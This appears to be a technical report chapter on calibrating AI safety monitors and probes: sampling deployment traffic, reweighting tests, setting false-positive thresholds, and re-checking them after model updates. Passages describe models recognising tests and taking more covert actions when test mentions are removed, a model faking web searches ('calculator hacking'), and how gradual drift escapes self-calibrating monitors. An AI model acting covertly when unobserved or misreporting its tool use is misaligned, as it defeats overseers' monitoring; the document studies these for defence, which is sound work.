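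Leading questions are another problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault, however minor, in every one. The appendix recommends including a "nothing notable" option.

### Dividing traffic into strata

An evaluator can begin with properties that software can record without judging the content: product, language, length, number of turns and tool use. Several of these affected the probes described earlier. For instance, long prompts diluted harmful passages, and collections of tool-use conversations caused many false alarms.

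Crossing every property with every other soon becomes impractical. Four products, five languages, four ranges of length, three ranges of turns, and tool use or no tool use give 480 combinations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would average about 21 per combination, and many combinations would have none. A more practical approach is to report each property separately and cross only those likely to interact, such as length and tool use.

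The shares also depend on what the evaluator counts. Suppose that 10% of conversations are about code and have 20 turns each, while the rest have two. Code then makes up 10% of conversations but

(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2) = 53%

of turns. A probe that runs on every turn needs the second figure. The published studies don't all use the same unit, since Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations, whereas Chatterji and colleagues sampled messages. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

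### Training a classifier to tell test inputs from real ones

Strata show only differences that someone thought to record. To look for other differences, an evaluator can mix equal numbers of test inputs and deployment inputs, train a classifier to tell them apart, and measure its accuracy on examples left out of training. Guessing would achieve 50% accuracy.

The accuracy has a precise meaning. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs. D, known as the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The best possible classifier always chooses the distribution under which an input is more likely, and its accuracy is

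best accuracy = 1/2 + D/2

A real classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so an accuracy of a implies that D is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. For example, 75% accuracy implies a D of at least 0.5.

If both distributions contain only harmless inputs, a detector's false-positive rate can also differ between them by at most D, because the inputs that raise an alarm are one particular set. This limit is hard to use because the classifier gives only a minimum for D, and low accuracy may just mean that the classifier is poor.

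A small difference can also do a lot of damage. Suppose that 2% of a product's harmless prompts are server logs, a type the test lacks, and that the other prompts are the same in both. D is then 0.02, and even the best classifier has an accuracy of only 51%. With 1,000 unseen examples, chance alone produces accuracies from about 47% to 53%, so the evaluator would probably notice nothing. But if a probe flags half of the logs and 1% of everything else, its false-positive rate is

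0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.98%

which is almost twice what the test showed.

A classifier could distinguish test prompts from user inputs with 99% accuracy just because the test prompts all end in a full stop and users rarely type one. A probe that ignores punctuation would be unaffected by this difference. The evaluator should therefore check what the classifier relies on, remove trivial formatting differences and retrain it.

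Williams and colleagues ran a related test on simulated agent sessions. A GPT-5.4 judge read the start of a session followed by two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time with the simplest simulation and 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance, when the language model that imitated the tools also had resources such as the original session, the matching code and a database of past tool outputs. A classifier trained on many such pairs might still find differences that this judge missed, especially since the researchers had tuned the simulator against the judge over eight rounds, though they also strengthened the judge.

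### Comparing activations

Evaluators can also compare the activations that two sets of inputs produce at the layer an interpretability tool reads. The simplest measure is the distance between the two average activations. More thorough measures also compare how each set's activations vary around its average.

A large distance doesn't necessarily harm a probe. If the average activation changes by a vector δ, the average score of a linear probe with weights w changes by w·δ, which is zero when δ is at right angles to w. In the earlier example, a probe's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 9.2% when every score rises by 1. If w has length 1, moving all the activations by 1 along w has this effect, while moving them by 10 at right angles to w changes no scores.

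The same shift can affect tools differently. A shift that doesn't affect a probe might still move activations into a region that an SAE reconstructs badly. The distance between activations is therefore most useful for choosing which inputs to label next.

### Reweighting a test set

As described earlier, an evaluator can correct for covariate shift by weighting each test result by how much more common the input is in deployment than in the test. This weight is called the density ratio:

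w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

When inputs are grouped into strata, each test input's weight is its stratum's share of deployment inputs divided by that stratum's share of test inputs. The reweighted result is the weighted average of the results on individual test inputs.

Suppose that a test has 900 prompts of type A and 100 of type B, but that deployment traffic is 20% A and 80% B. Each A prompt gets a weight of 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 and each B prompt a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8. The weighted average now matches the traffic, but most of it depends on only 100 prompts. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision:

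(sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.222² + 100 × 8²) ≈ 155

The 1,000 prompts are about as informative as 155 prompts drawn from deployment, assuming that results vary equally within the two types. For an error rate near 10%, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for 1,000 deployment prompts.

Without clear strata, the classifier from the previous test can supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of both kinds of input and assigns a prompt a probability c of coming from deployment, the density ratio is approximately

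w = c / (1 − c)

A prompt with c = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with c = 0.999 gets a weight of 999. If one prompt in a test set of 1,000 has a weight of 999 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only about 4. Reweighting therefore works worst when test inputs and deployment inputs are easiest to tell apart, and in that case the evaluator needs new test inputs.

### Sampling more from rare strata

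Developers who can sample their own traffic can avoid some of this loss by deciding in advance how many inputs to take from each stratum. Suppose 98% of harmless conversations are ordinary chats and 2% are agent sessions, and a probe has a false-positive rate of 1% on the chats and 10% on the agent sessions. The table compares two ways of choosing 1,000 conversations to label.

| Sample | Agent sessions | Standard error for agents | Standard error overall |
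|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 20 | 6.7 points | 0.34 points |
| Half from each stratum | 500 | 1.3 points | 0.44 points |

The random sample can't establish whether the probe works on agent sessions. The equal split gives a useful answer and makes the overall rate only slightly less precise, if the evaluator weights the two results by 0.98 and 0.02. A simple average would give 5.5%, but the true overall rate is 1.18%.

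If only the overall rate mattered, the best allocation would sample each stratum in proportion to its share of traffic times the standard deviation of its results, which here gives about 942 chats and 58 agent sessions. The right design therefore depends on whether the developer will use one threshold for everyone or wants to know the results for each group of users.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future work use the same approach for rare failures. A developer would sample more of the conversations where failures seem likely, then correct for the oversampling.

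### Models that recognise tests

A model may be able to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole sessions as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of sessions from each group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations, which implies a D of at least about 0.94 between the tests and production. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or instructions to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

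Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In alignment evaluations, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in production. There is some evidence that thinking about being tested affects behaviour. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports on experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions when researchers removed mentions of testing from their reasoning, and fewer when researchers added such mentions.

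A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic used a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, to look for this in Claude Opus 4.6. In one scenario, Claude learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him, gave ethical reasons, and did not mention a test. But the autoencoder's descriptions referred to a "safety evaluation context". Such descriptions appeared at a rate above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while Claude's written mentions of testing stayed near zero in most of them.

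These results are suggestive, but the autoencoder makes many mistakes. Its descriptions got general topics right about 64% of the time and specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. The 5% rate is also hard to interpret without the rate on ordinary conversations, since the autoencoder might sometimes mention tests when there is no test. And a model may represent the idea of a test without acting on it.

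A deception probe can learn to detect the model's recognition of a test instead of deception if all the deceptive training examples come from contrived scenarios and the honest ones from ordinary chats. It could then do very well on other contrived scenarios and miss deception in real use. Honest and deceptive answers to the same scenarios would provide a control.

It also helps to know what makes a test distinguishable from deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from real deployments and ran summarised versions of them in the software used for evaluations. Comparing these runs with the original deployments and with ordinary evaluations separates the effect of the task from that of the environment.

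### Evaluations built from production conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid artificial inputs altogether. They selected user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to the selected message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same checks on its real conversations to measure how accurate their predictions had been.

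The replayed conversations were much less recognisable as tests. On all three of the study's measures of test awareness, their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates.

Across three model releases, a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. Predictions based on the replayed conversations got the direction of change right in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, predicting no change from the previous model's rates worked about as well overall as using the replayed conversations.

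The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. To find the source of such errors, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations. Differences between the old and new conversations would have put predictions off by a factor of at most about 2.5. The larger errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. Real user messages are therefore not enough to evaluate a model that relies on tools.

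The study measured misbehaviour rather than the accuracy of interpretability tools. But replaying a conversation also produces activations, so a developer could run a probe on them before release and estimate how often it would raise an alarm on the new model. The factor of 2.5 wouldn't carry over to the probe, because its false alarms may respond quite differently to a change in traffic.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method by replaying conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. When the researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models, their predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons. These results make WildChat a usable guide to ChatGPT's consumer chats, but they may not hold for other companies'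 models, and WildChat can't substitute for agent traffic.

### Changes after release and access for outsiders

A description of traffic can go out of date quickly. In the ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in 2024 to 73% in 2025. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often changed more from week to week under one model than when a new model replaced it, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during this time, so users' behaviour may explain only part of the variation. The researchers used conversations from longer periods partly to cover seasonal patterns, but they now suspect that recent ones would have given better predictions.

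A release can also change the traffic directly. If a model gets a new tool, users will send requests that never appeared in the old logs, and developers can measure these only after they arrive.

Most outside researchers can't measure a deployed model's inputs directly. Each research team in Anthropic's pilot received only descriptions of conversation groups and each group's share of the roughly 250,000 conversations it studied. Researchers can use those shares to weight a public test set. But without the text, they can't compute activations, train a classifier to compare the inputs, or check whether a stratum called "debugging" contains the same kind of prompts as their own.

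METR has since gained broader access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received tools broadly comparable to those Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may redact customer data and some details of its models.

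## Setting thresholds and reporting calibration for deployment

Setting a threshold so that ten of 1,000 sampled harmless conversations exceed it does not guarantee a 1% false-positive rate, because samples vary by chance. The true rate will be above 1% slightly more than half the time. An operator who wants to be confident that the rate is no higher than 1% needs a stricter threshold, and how much stricter depends on the sample size.

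### Thresholds from ranked scores

Suppose an operator scores m harmless conversations and uses the highest score as the threshold. Let α be the budget, and call the score that exactly a share α of all harmless traffic exceeds the limit. The threshold breaks the budget only if it lies below the limit, which means that all m sampled scores lie below it. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of breaking the budget is

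(1 − α)ᵐ

If the operator accepts a chance of at most δ, the sample must satisfy

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For δ = 5%, this gives a minimum of 29 conversations for a 10% budget, 59 for a 5% budget and 299 for a 1% budget. With fewer, no finite threshold satisfies the guarantee.

A larger sample allows a lower threshold. A threshold set at the r-th highest of m sampled scores exceeds the false-positive budget α only if fewer than r of those scores lie above the limit, the score at which the true false-positive rate equals α. The number of scores above the limit follows a binomial distribution with mean αm, so the operator chooses the largest r for which the probability of fewer than r is at most δ. The true false-positive rate then averages r/(m + 1). The table shows this calculation for a 1% budget with 95% confidence.

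| Harmless conversations | Threshold | Average true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0.33% |
| 473 | 2nd highest | 0.42% |
| 913 | 5th highest | 0.55% |
| 1,568 | 10th highest | 0.64% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% |

A sample of 299 is enough for the guarantee but uses only a third of the false-alarm budget on average, so the detector misses targets that a lower threshold would have caught. Statisticians knew this method before language models were monitored. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) credits Tong and colleagues with a version called the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm.

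A weaker guarantee needs fewer samples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) compares thresholds that meet the budget with high probability to thresholds that meet it on average across all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. For a 1% budget, the average guarantee needs only 99 harmless samples. But an operator has only one calibration set, and a threshold at the highest of its 99 scores has a 0.99⁹⁹ = 37% chance of exceeding the budget. Even 99 samples can be too many to collect. *ConfGuard* (2026), which monitors AI agents that plan machine maintenance, had 50 engines in each half of its calibration data, so at the 1% setting its threshold became infinite and the monitor never intervened.

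Neither guarantee covers missed cases. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a model's solutions to maths problems using either a separate model trained to check each step or the solver's own token probabilities. When they allowed false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, they caught over 90% of the wrong ones with the separate model and about half with the token probabilities.

### What the guarantee assumes

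The high-probability guarantee requires the calibration samples and future harmless inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution. Three hundred messages from ten users are not 300 independent samples, so an operator should take one conversation per user, or one task per user if the detector can raise several alarms in a task. The operator must also finalize the probe before seeing the calibration scores, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if they set thresholds for five probes on the same sample and keep the one that looks best.

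The guarantee covers the overall rate, not the rate for each language or product. A threshold can meet a 1% budget overall while flagging 5% of agent sessions. Guaranteeing a rate for agent sessions requires a separate threshold and at least 299 harmless agent sessions.

The samples must also be harmless. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, there is a 26% chance that 299 unchecked conversations include at least one harmful one. That conversation may well have the highest score, and the threshold would then be set at the score of a real attack. Reading the highest-scoring conversations before setting the threshold is an easy way to prevent this.

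Tied scores can also cause problems, since many prompts may share the score chosen as the threshold. Gao raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold, which makes the guarantee more conservative but keeps it valid.

The guarantee no longer holds when the harmless traffic changes or when the operator changes the model, the probe or the rule that combines scores. Collecting more samples from the old traffic does not restore it.

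### Gao's audit of activation monitors

In October 2026, Gao published an audit that tests the thresholds of activation monitors and the claims researchers base on those thresholds. The audit begins with an eight-part contract, which the evaluator fixes before the test. The table shows how Gao filled it in for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain malicious instructions.

| Part | What it fixes | Entry for AgentDojo |
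|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor predicts | Whether the agent carries out the malicious instruction |
| Observability | What a monitor without access to activations can see | The full history up to the malicious tool output |
| Identity | What may not appear in both training and test data | The same user task |
| Timing | When the monitor computes its score | At the model's next step, before the agent acts |
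| Unit | What counts as one case | Ten attempts at the same task |
| Comparator | The rival monitor | A text classifier that also uses forecasts from a larger Qwen model |
| Calibration | The data and rule behind the threshold | Ranked scores from 100 separate harmless cases |
| Cost | What monitoring and alarms cost | Computing cost of reading activations; no figures for human review or blocked work |

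The results can then support one of three levels of claim. "Representation accessibility" means that a probe ranks unseen cases well, so the activations contain usable information about the target. "Restricted predictive value" means that activations also improve on a competent monitor that reads the same history as text. "Alarm-policy validity" requires a threshold, fixed in advance, whose false-positive rate stays within budget on enough test cases. Gao also required a true-positive rate of at least 80% for this level.

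Comparing probes with text monitors matters because the model computes its activations from its input. A text monitor with unlimited data and computing power could therefore match any probe, so a probe's advantage is always over a particular text monitor.

Gao audited monitors on four tasks. One used the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues, and in another, the monitor predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. The other two tasks involved agents. One used AgentDojo, and the other used ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent operates customer-management software and the monitor predicts whether it will fail. The table shows the monitors that read only activations, with thresholds set for 95% confidence.

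| Task | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | FPR / TPR at 5% setting | FPR / TPR at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0.0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, average over tokens | 100 | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 10.5% |
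| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

On high-stakes conversations, the monitor's false-positive rate (FPR) was far below the allowed limit. This is expected when the ranking method is used on a small sample, because a threshold set at the highest of 69 scores gives an average FPR of 1/70, or 1.4%. Adding activations to the text monitor still raised the true-positive rate on these conversations from 37.8% to 64.2% at the 5% setting.

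The monitors failed in two separate ways on AgentDojo. At the 5% setting, the averaging monitor missed all 38 successful attacks, and the last-token monitor, which Gao had named in advance as the main one, caught only two. At the 10% setting, the last-token monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the text monitor and the combined monitor each did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time. All the cases came from one benchmark, but the calibration and test sets contained different user tasks, which may have been enough to break the guarantee.

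At the 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where its false-alarm rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

On ST-WebAgentBench, the test data alone contained 2,237 scored steps, but many of them came from the same task template. When counted by template, the calibration data had only 23 independent harmless units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget. Gao therefore set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

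None of the four monitors reached alarm-policy validity. The monitors for high-stakes conversations and for refusals reached restricted predictive value, and the two agent monitors reached only representation accessibility.

An exploratory result on refusals suggests that the way researchers train probes is part of the problem. When Gao trained a probe to rank well only where the false-positive rate (FPR) is below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its realised FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results before trying this, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting reduced the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%.

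The audit has too little data to show that activation monitors fail in general. Gao had required at least 40 cases in which the agent obeyed the malicious instruction, but AgentDojo produced only 38. Catching none of the 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo involved one type of attack. The results also depend heavily on whether attempts are counted singly or in groups of ten. When Gao counted single attempts, the TPR of the combined monitor at the 10% setting ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which attempt was used. An operator whose agents try each task once would need a new threshold and a new test.

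### Checking a threshold after a model update

A model update ends the guarantee even if the traffic stays the same. Shire and Kim measured the largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when they replaced a base model with its chat version, which few products would do. The four updates they tested from one released chat model to the next are a better guide to what a deployed product would experience.

| Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | AUROC before | AUROC after |
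|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 3.1 | 2.25 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 2.5 | 1.03 | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to 3.5 | 1.17 | 0.978 | 0.977 |

Two of the four thresholds remained usable, but the AUROCs don't indicate which two. The rate can also change for one kind of input while the overall rate stays stable. After the Phi update, the probe flagged 2.2 times as many prompts from a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous.

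To detect such changes without new labels, Shire and Kim use the stored harmless prompts that originally set the threshold. They run these prompts through the updated model and compare the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the probe's scores before and after. If the scores are roughly normal, the false-positive rate at threshold T changes by a factor of about

G = P(Z > (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z > (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

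where Z is a standard normal variable and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the update. The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Suppose scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update, so a threshold of 2.33 flagged 1% of harmless prompts. If the update raises the mean to 0.5, the estimated rate is 3.4%. If it also raises the standard deviation to 1.2, the estimate is 6.4%. In the real data, among base-model updates that noticeably changed the rate, the mean and standard deviation together accounted for the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 86% of cases, compared with 27% for the mean alone.

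The check caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and it passed 90% of the others. Counting how many stored prompts exceeded the old threshold did about as well, with 94% and 89%. A rule based on AUROC caught 2%. An operator who has kept the prompts can therefore use the count, which doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed.

If the rate has changed, the operator can reset the threshold using the stored prompts' new scores. In nine comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The operator needs the text of the prompts because the old scores don't apply to a new model. The prompts must also still resemble the product's harmless traffic. Anyone who can tamper with this reference data can change what the detector catches, so the operator has to protect the data.

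Resetting the threshold corrects only the false-positive rate. In the worst case above, the true-positive rate fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after the reset. The operator can detect such a loss only by also running labelled harmful prompts through the new model.

Shire and Kim tested open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Most of the large increases came from updates of base models. They tested the base models with a different prompt format from most of the chat models, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the update.

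### Thresholds that adjust themselves

An operator without stored prompts might reset the threshold on live traffic so that it flags the same share of prompts as before. Shire and Kim tried this on traffic in which 1% of prompts were harmful, and it worked while the harmful share stayed at 1%. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the new thresholds caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts, because the additional ones had pushed the thresholds up.

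Some monitors make this kind of adjustment continuously. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule. Let q be the threshold, α the target alarm rate and η the step size, and let e be 1 if the current input raises an alarm and 0 if it does not. After each input,

new q = q + η(e − α)

An alarm raises the threshold by η(1 − α), and an input without an alarm lowers it by ηα. Adding up all the changes over n inputs gives

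average alarm rate − α = (final q − initial q) / (ηn)

If the threshold stays within a limited range, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as n grows. The long-run alarm rate therefore meets its target whatever the inputs are, even attacks. If the target is 1% and harmful requests settle at 5% of traffic, the monitor will return to flagging 1% of traffic and so miss at least four fifths of the harmful requests.

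The formula also limits how many extra alarms a change in scores can produce. If every score rises by d and stays there, the threshold eventually rises by d as well, and the monitor raises only about d/η extra alarms in total. In Atarmla's simulations, with η = 0.05, a rise of one standard deviation produced exactly 20 extra alarms, too few to notice in a product with a million conversations a day.

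A slow rise in scores is even harder to detect from the alarm rate. If scores increase by c per input, the alarm rate settles at α + c/η as long as the threshold can keep up. With a 10% target, an increase of 0.0005 standard deviations per input raised the alarm rate only to 11%, although that adds up to five standard deviations over 10,000 inputs. In another simulation, a sudden rise of four standard deviations briefly pushed the alarm rate to 26%, while a gradual rise of eight never pushed it above 14%.

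Some of these missed detections are unavoidable for any monitor that has to tolerate harmless drift. Suppose a monitor must keep its false-alarm rate under any harmless drift of up to v per input, in either direction. If harmless drift lowers scores by v per input while a real problem raises them by 2v, the observed scores rise by v per input, which the monitor must tolerate. Atarmla proves that, in this worst case, no monitor can reliably detect a problem that raises scores by 2v per input or less. Detection may still be possible if harmless scores are steady.

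These results come from mathematics and simulated scores, not from probes on real traffic. They still suggest recording the threshold as well as the alarm rate, because in the simulations the threshold rose as the problem grew while the alarm rate looked normal. A threshold can also rise for harmless reasons, so someone has to read a sample of the traffic to find the cause. Keeping a fixed set of harmless prompts also gives the operator a baseline that doesn't change with live traffic.

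### Scores as probabilities

Operators who use a probe's score as a probability, for example to send the most suspicious conversations to human reviewers first, need calibrated scores as well as a threshold. A reliability diagram shows calibration by grouping inputs with similar scores into bins and plotting each bin's average score against the share of its inputs that have the property. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses ten bins. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its bins lie on the diagonal. Scores are too high in bins that fall below it.

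The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram as the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of inputs in bin) × |average score − observed share|

Suppose a probe gives 900 prompts a score of 0.1, and 15% of them are harmful, and gives another 100 a score of 0.9, and 50% of them are harmful. The ECE is

0.9 × |0.1 − 0.15| + 0.1 × |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.085

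If an evaluator puts all 1,000 prompts in one bin, the average score is 0.18, the observed share is 0.185, and the ECE falls to 0.005. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that ECE depends on the choice of bins and can be substantially biased. A useless probe can also have an ECE of zero, for example by giving every prompt a score of 0.001 when 0.1% of prompts are harmful. The paper therefore relies mainly on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (0 or 1), and on log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

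Calibration tends to get worse under distribution shift, a finding that *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* and *CALIBER* (2026) both credit to a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues. Methods that improve calibration can also be worse at ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong. In *CALIBER*'s tests on unfamiliar questions, some rival methods were slightly better at predicting which answers were wrong but had less accurate probabilities.

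*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports an extreme case of miscalibration on new data. Its probe reads the activations of models that answer questions about videos and predicts whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer. The probe's ECE was 0.10 to 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Its accuracy on that benchmark was 13.8% at the old threshold and 86.8% at a threshold chosen on the new data, so the probe still carried useful information even though its scores had become badly misleading.

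Repairing such scores usually requires labels. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, stretches or compresses the scores around 0.5 without moving any across it, so it can't fix decisions at that threshold. The usual correction for label shift starts from the share of inputs the probe flags, and that share is wrong when the threshold is wrong. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, relabelling helped only when the base rate had changed, and otherwise slightly reduced accuracy. Shire and Kim also describe a study of probes that predict errors in vision-language models. The study shows that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can work for every model update.

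Rescaling a probe's scores cannot fix a worse ranking. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On three other styles of text, their AUROC was 0.095 lower on average. Platt scaling would leave that AUROC unchanged because it passes every score through the same rising curve, which preserves their order.

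Well-calibrated probabilities don't guarantee that a classifier will meet a target false-positive rate. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), which tests language models as classifiers, methods without a finite-sample guarantee missed a 1% target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, even on familiar data, and one exceeded it by 3.0 points. Operators who need both therefore have to check the false-positive rate as well as calibration.

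### A worked report

Consider an invented detector of malicious requests with a 1% false-positive budget. Its operator tests it on 3,000 harmless sessions and finds 14 false alarms in 2,700 chats (0.52%) and 12 in 300 agent sessions (4.0%). The pooled rate is 26/3,000, or 0.87%, which appears to meet the budget. If a customer's harmless traffic is half chats and half agent sessions, the rate becomes

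0.5 × 0.52% + 0.5 × 4.0% = 2.26%

with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.4%. The detector is the same, but this customer gets more than twice the false alarms that the budget allows. Using the measured rates, the detector stays within 1% only while agent sessions make up less than about 14% of harmless traffic. A useful report gives readers enough detail to work this out for themselves.

| Item | Entry in the invented report |
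|---|---|
| Traffic | Random harmless sessions from the company's own assistant, 1–14 November 2026; business customers excluded |
| Unit | One session, counted once however many alarms it raises |
| Versions | Model, probe, layer and system prompt, each with a version number |
| Threshold | 5th highest score of 1,000 separate harmless sessions from October; 1% budget, 95% confidence |
| Realised FPR, chats | 14 of 2,700: 0.52% (95% interval 0.28% to 0.87%) |
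| Realised FPR, agents | 12 of 300: 4.0% (2.1% to 6.9%) |
| TPR, direct requests | 188 of 200: 94% (90% to 97%) |
| TPR, known jailbreaks | 141 of 200: 71% (64% to 77%) |
| TPR, instructions hidden in tool outputs | 31 of 100: 31% (22% to 41%) |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027, or earlier if any version changes or agent sessions exceed 14% of harmless traffic |

Separate TPRs matter as much as separate FPRs. The average TPR over the 500 attacks would be 72%, which hides the detector's weakness against the attacks most relevant to agents. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the realised FPR on traffic like the product's and the TPR for each family of attacks. The report should also include the source of the attacks, since a TPR measured on attacks written for testing may not hold for real attackers.

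No formula predicts how fast traffic will change, so the operator has to judge the expiry date, and can base it on how much the rates varied in earlier months. In this example, the operator should also set a separate threshold for agents. The 300 harmless agent sessions are just enough for a 1% budget if the threshold is their highest score, but the operator would need fresh sessions to measure the realised rate at the new threshold.

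An explanation needs a similar report. Suppose a team claims its method explains why an assistant refuses requests. The team draws 200 refusals at random from the same two weeks and decides in advance to count an explanation as successful if it correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. The method gives a correct prediction for 46 refusals, a wrong one for 31, and no explanation for the other 123.

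The team should report the sampling rule and the share of inputs explained correctly, which is 46 of 200, or 23%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 29%. It should also report that 46 of the 77 explanations the method produced were right, or 60%, so that readers know how far to trust an explanation when they get one. The report should also include the failures, grouped by kind of input. If most of the 123 missing explanations came from long conversations, users would know not to rely on the method there. For any worked example, the team should say whether it picked the example by hand or drew it at random from the 46 successes.
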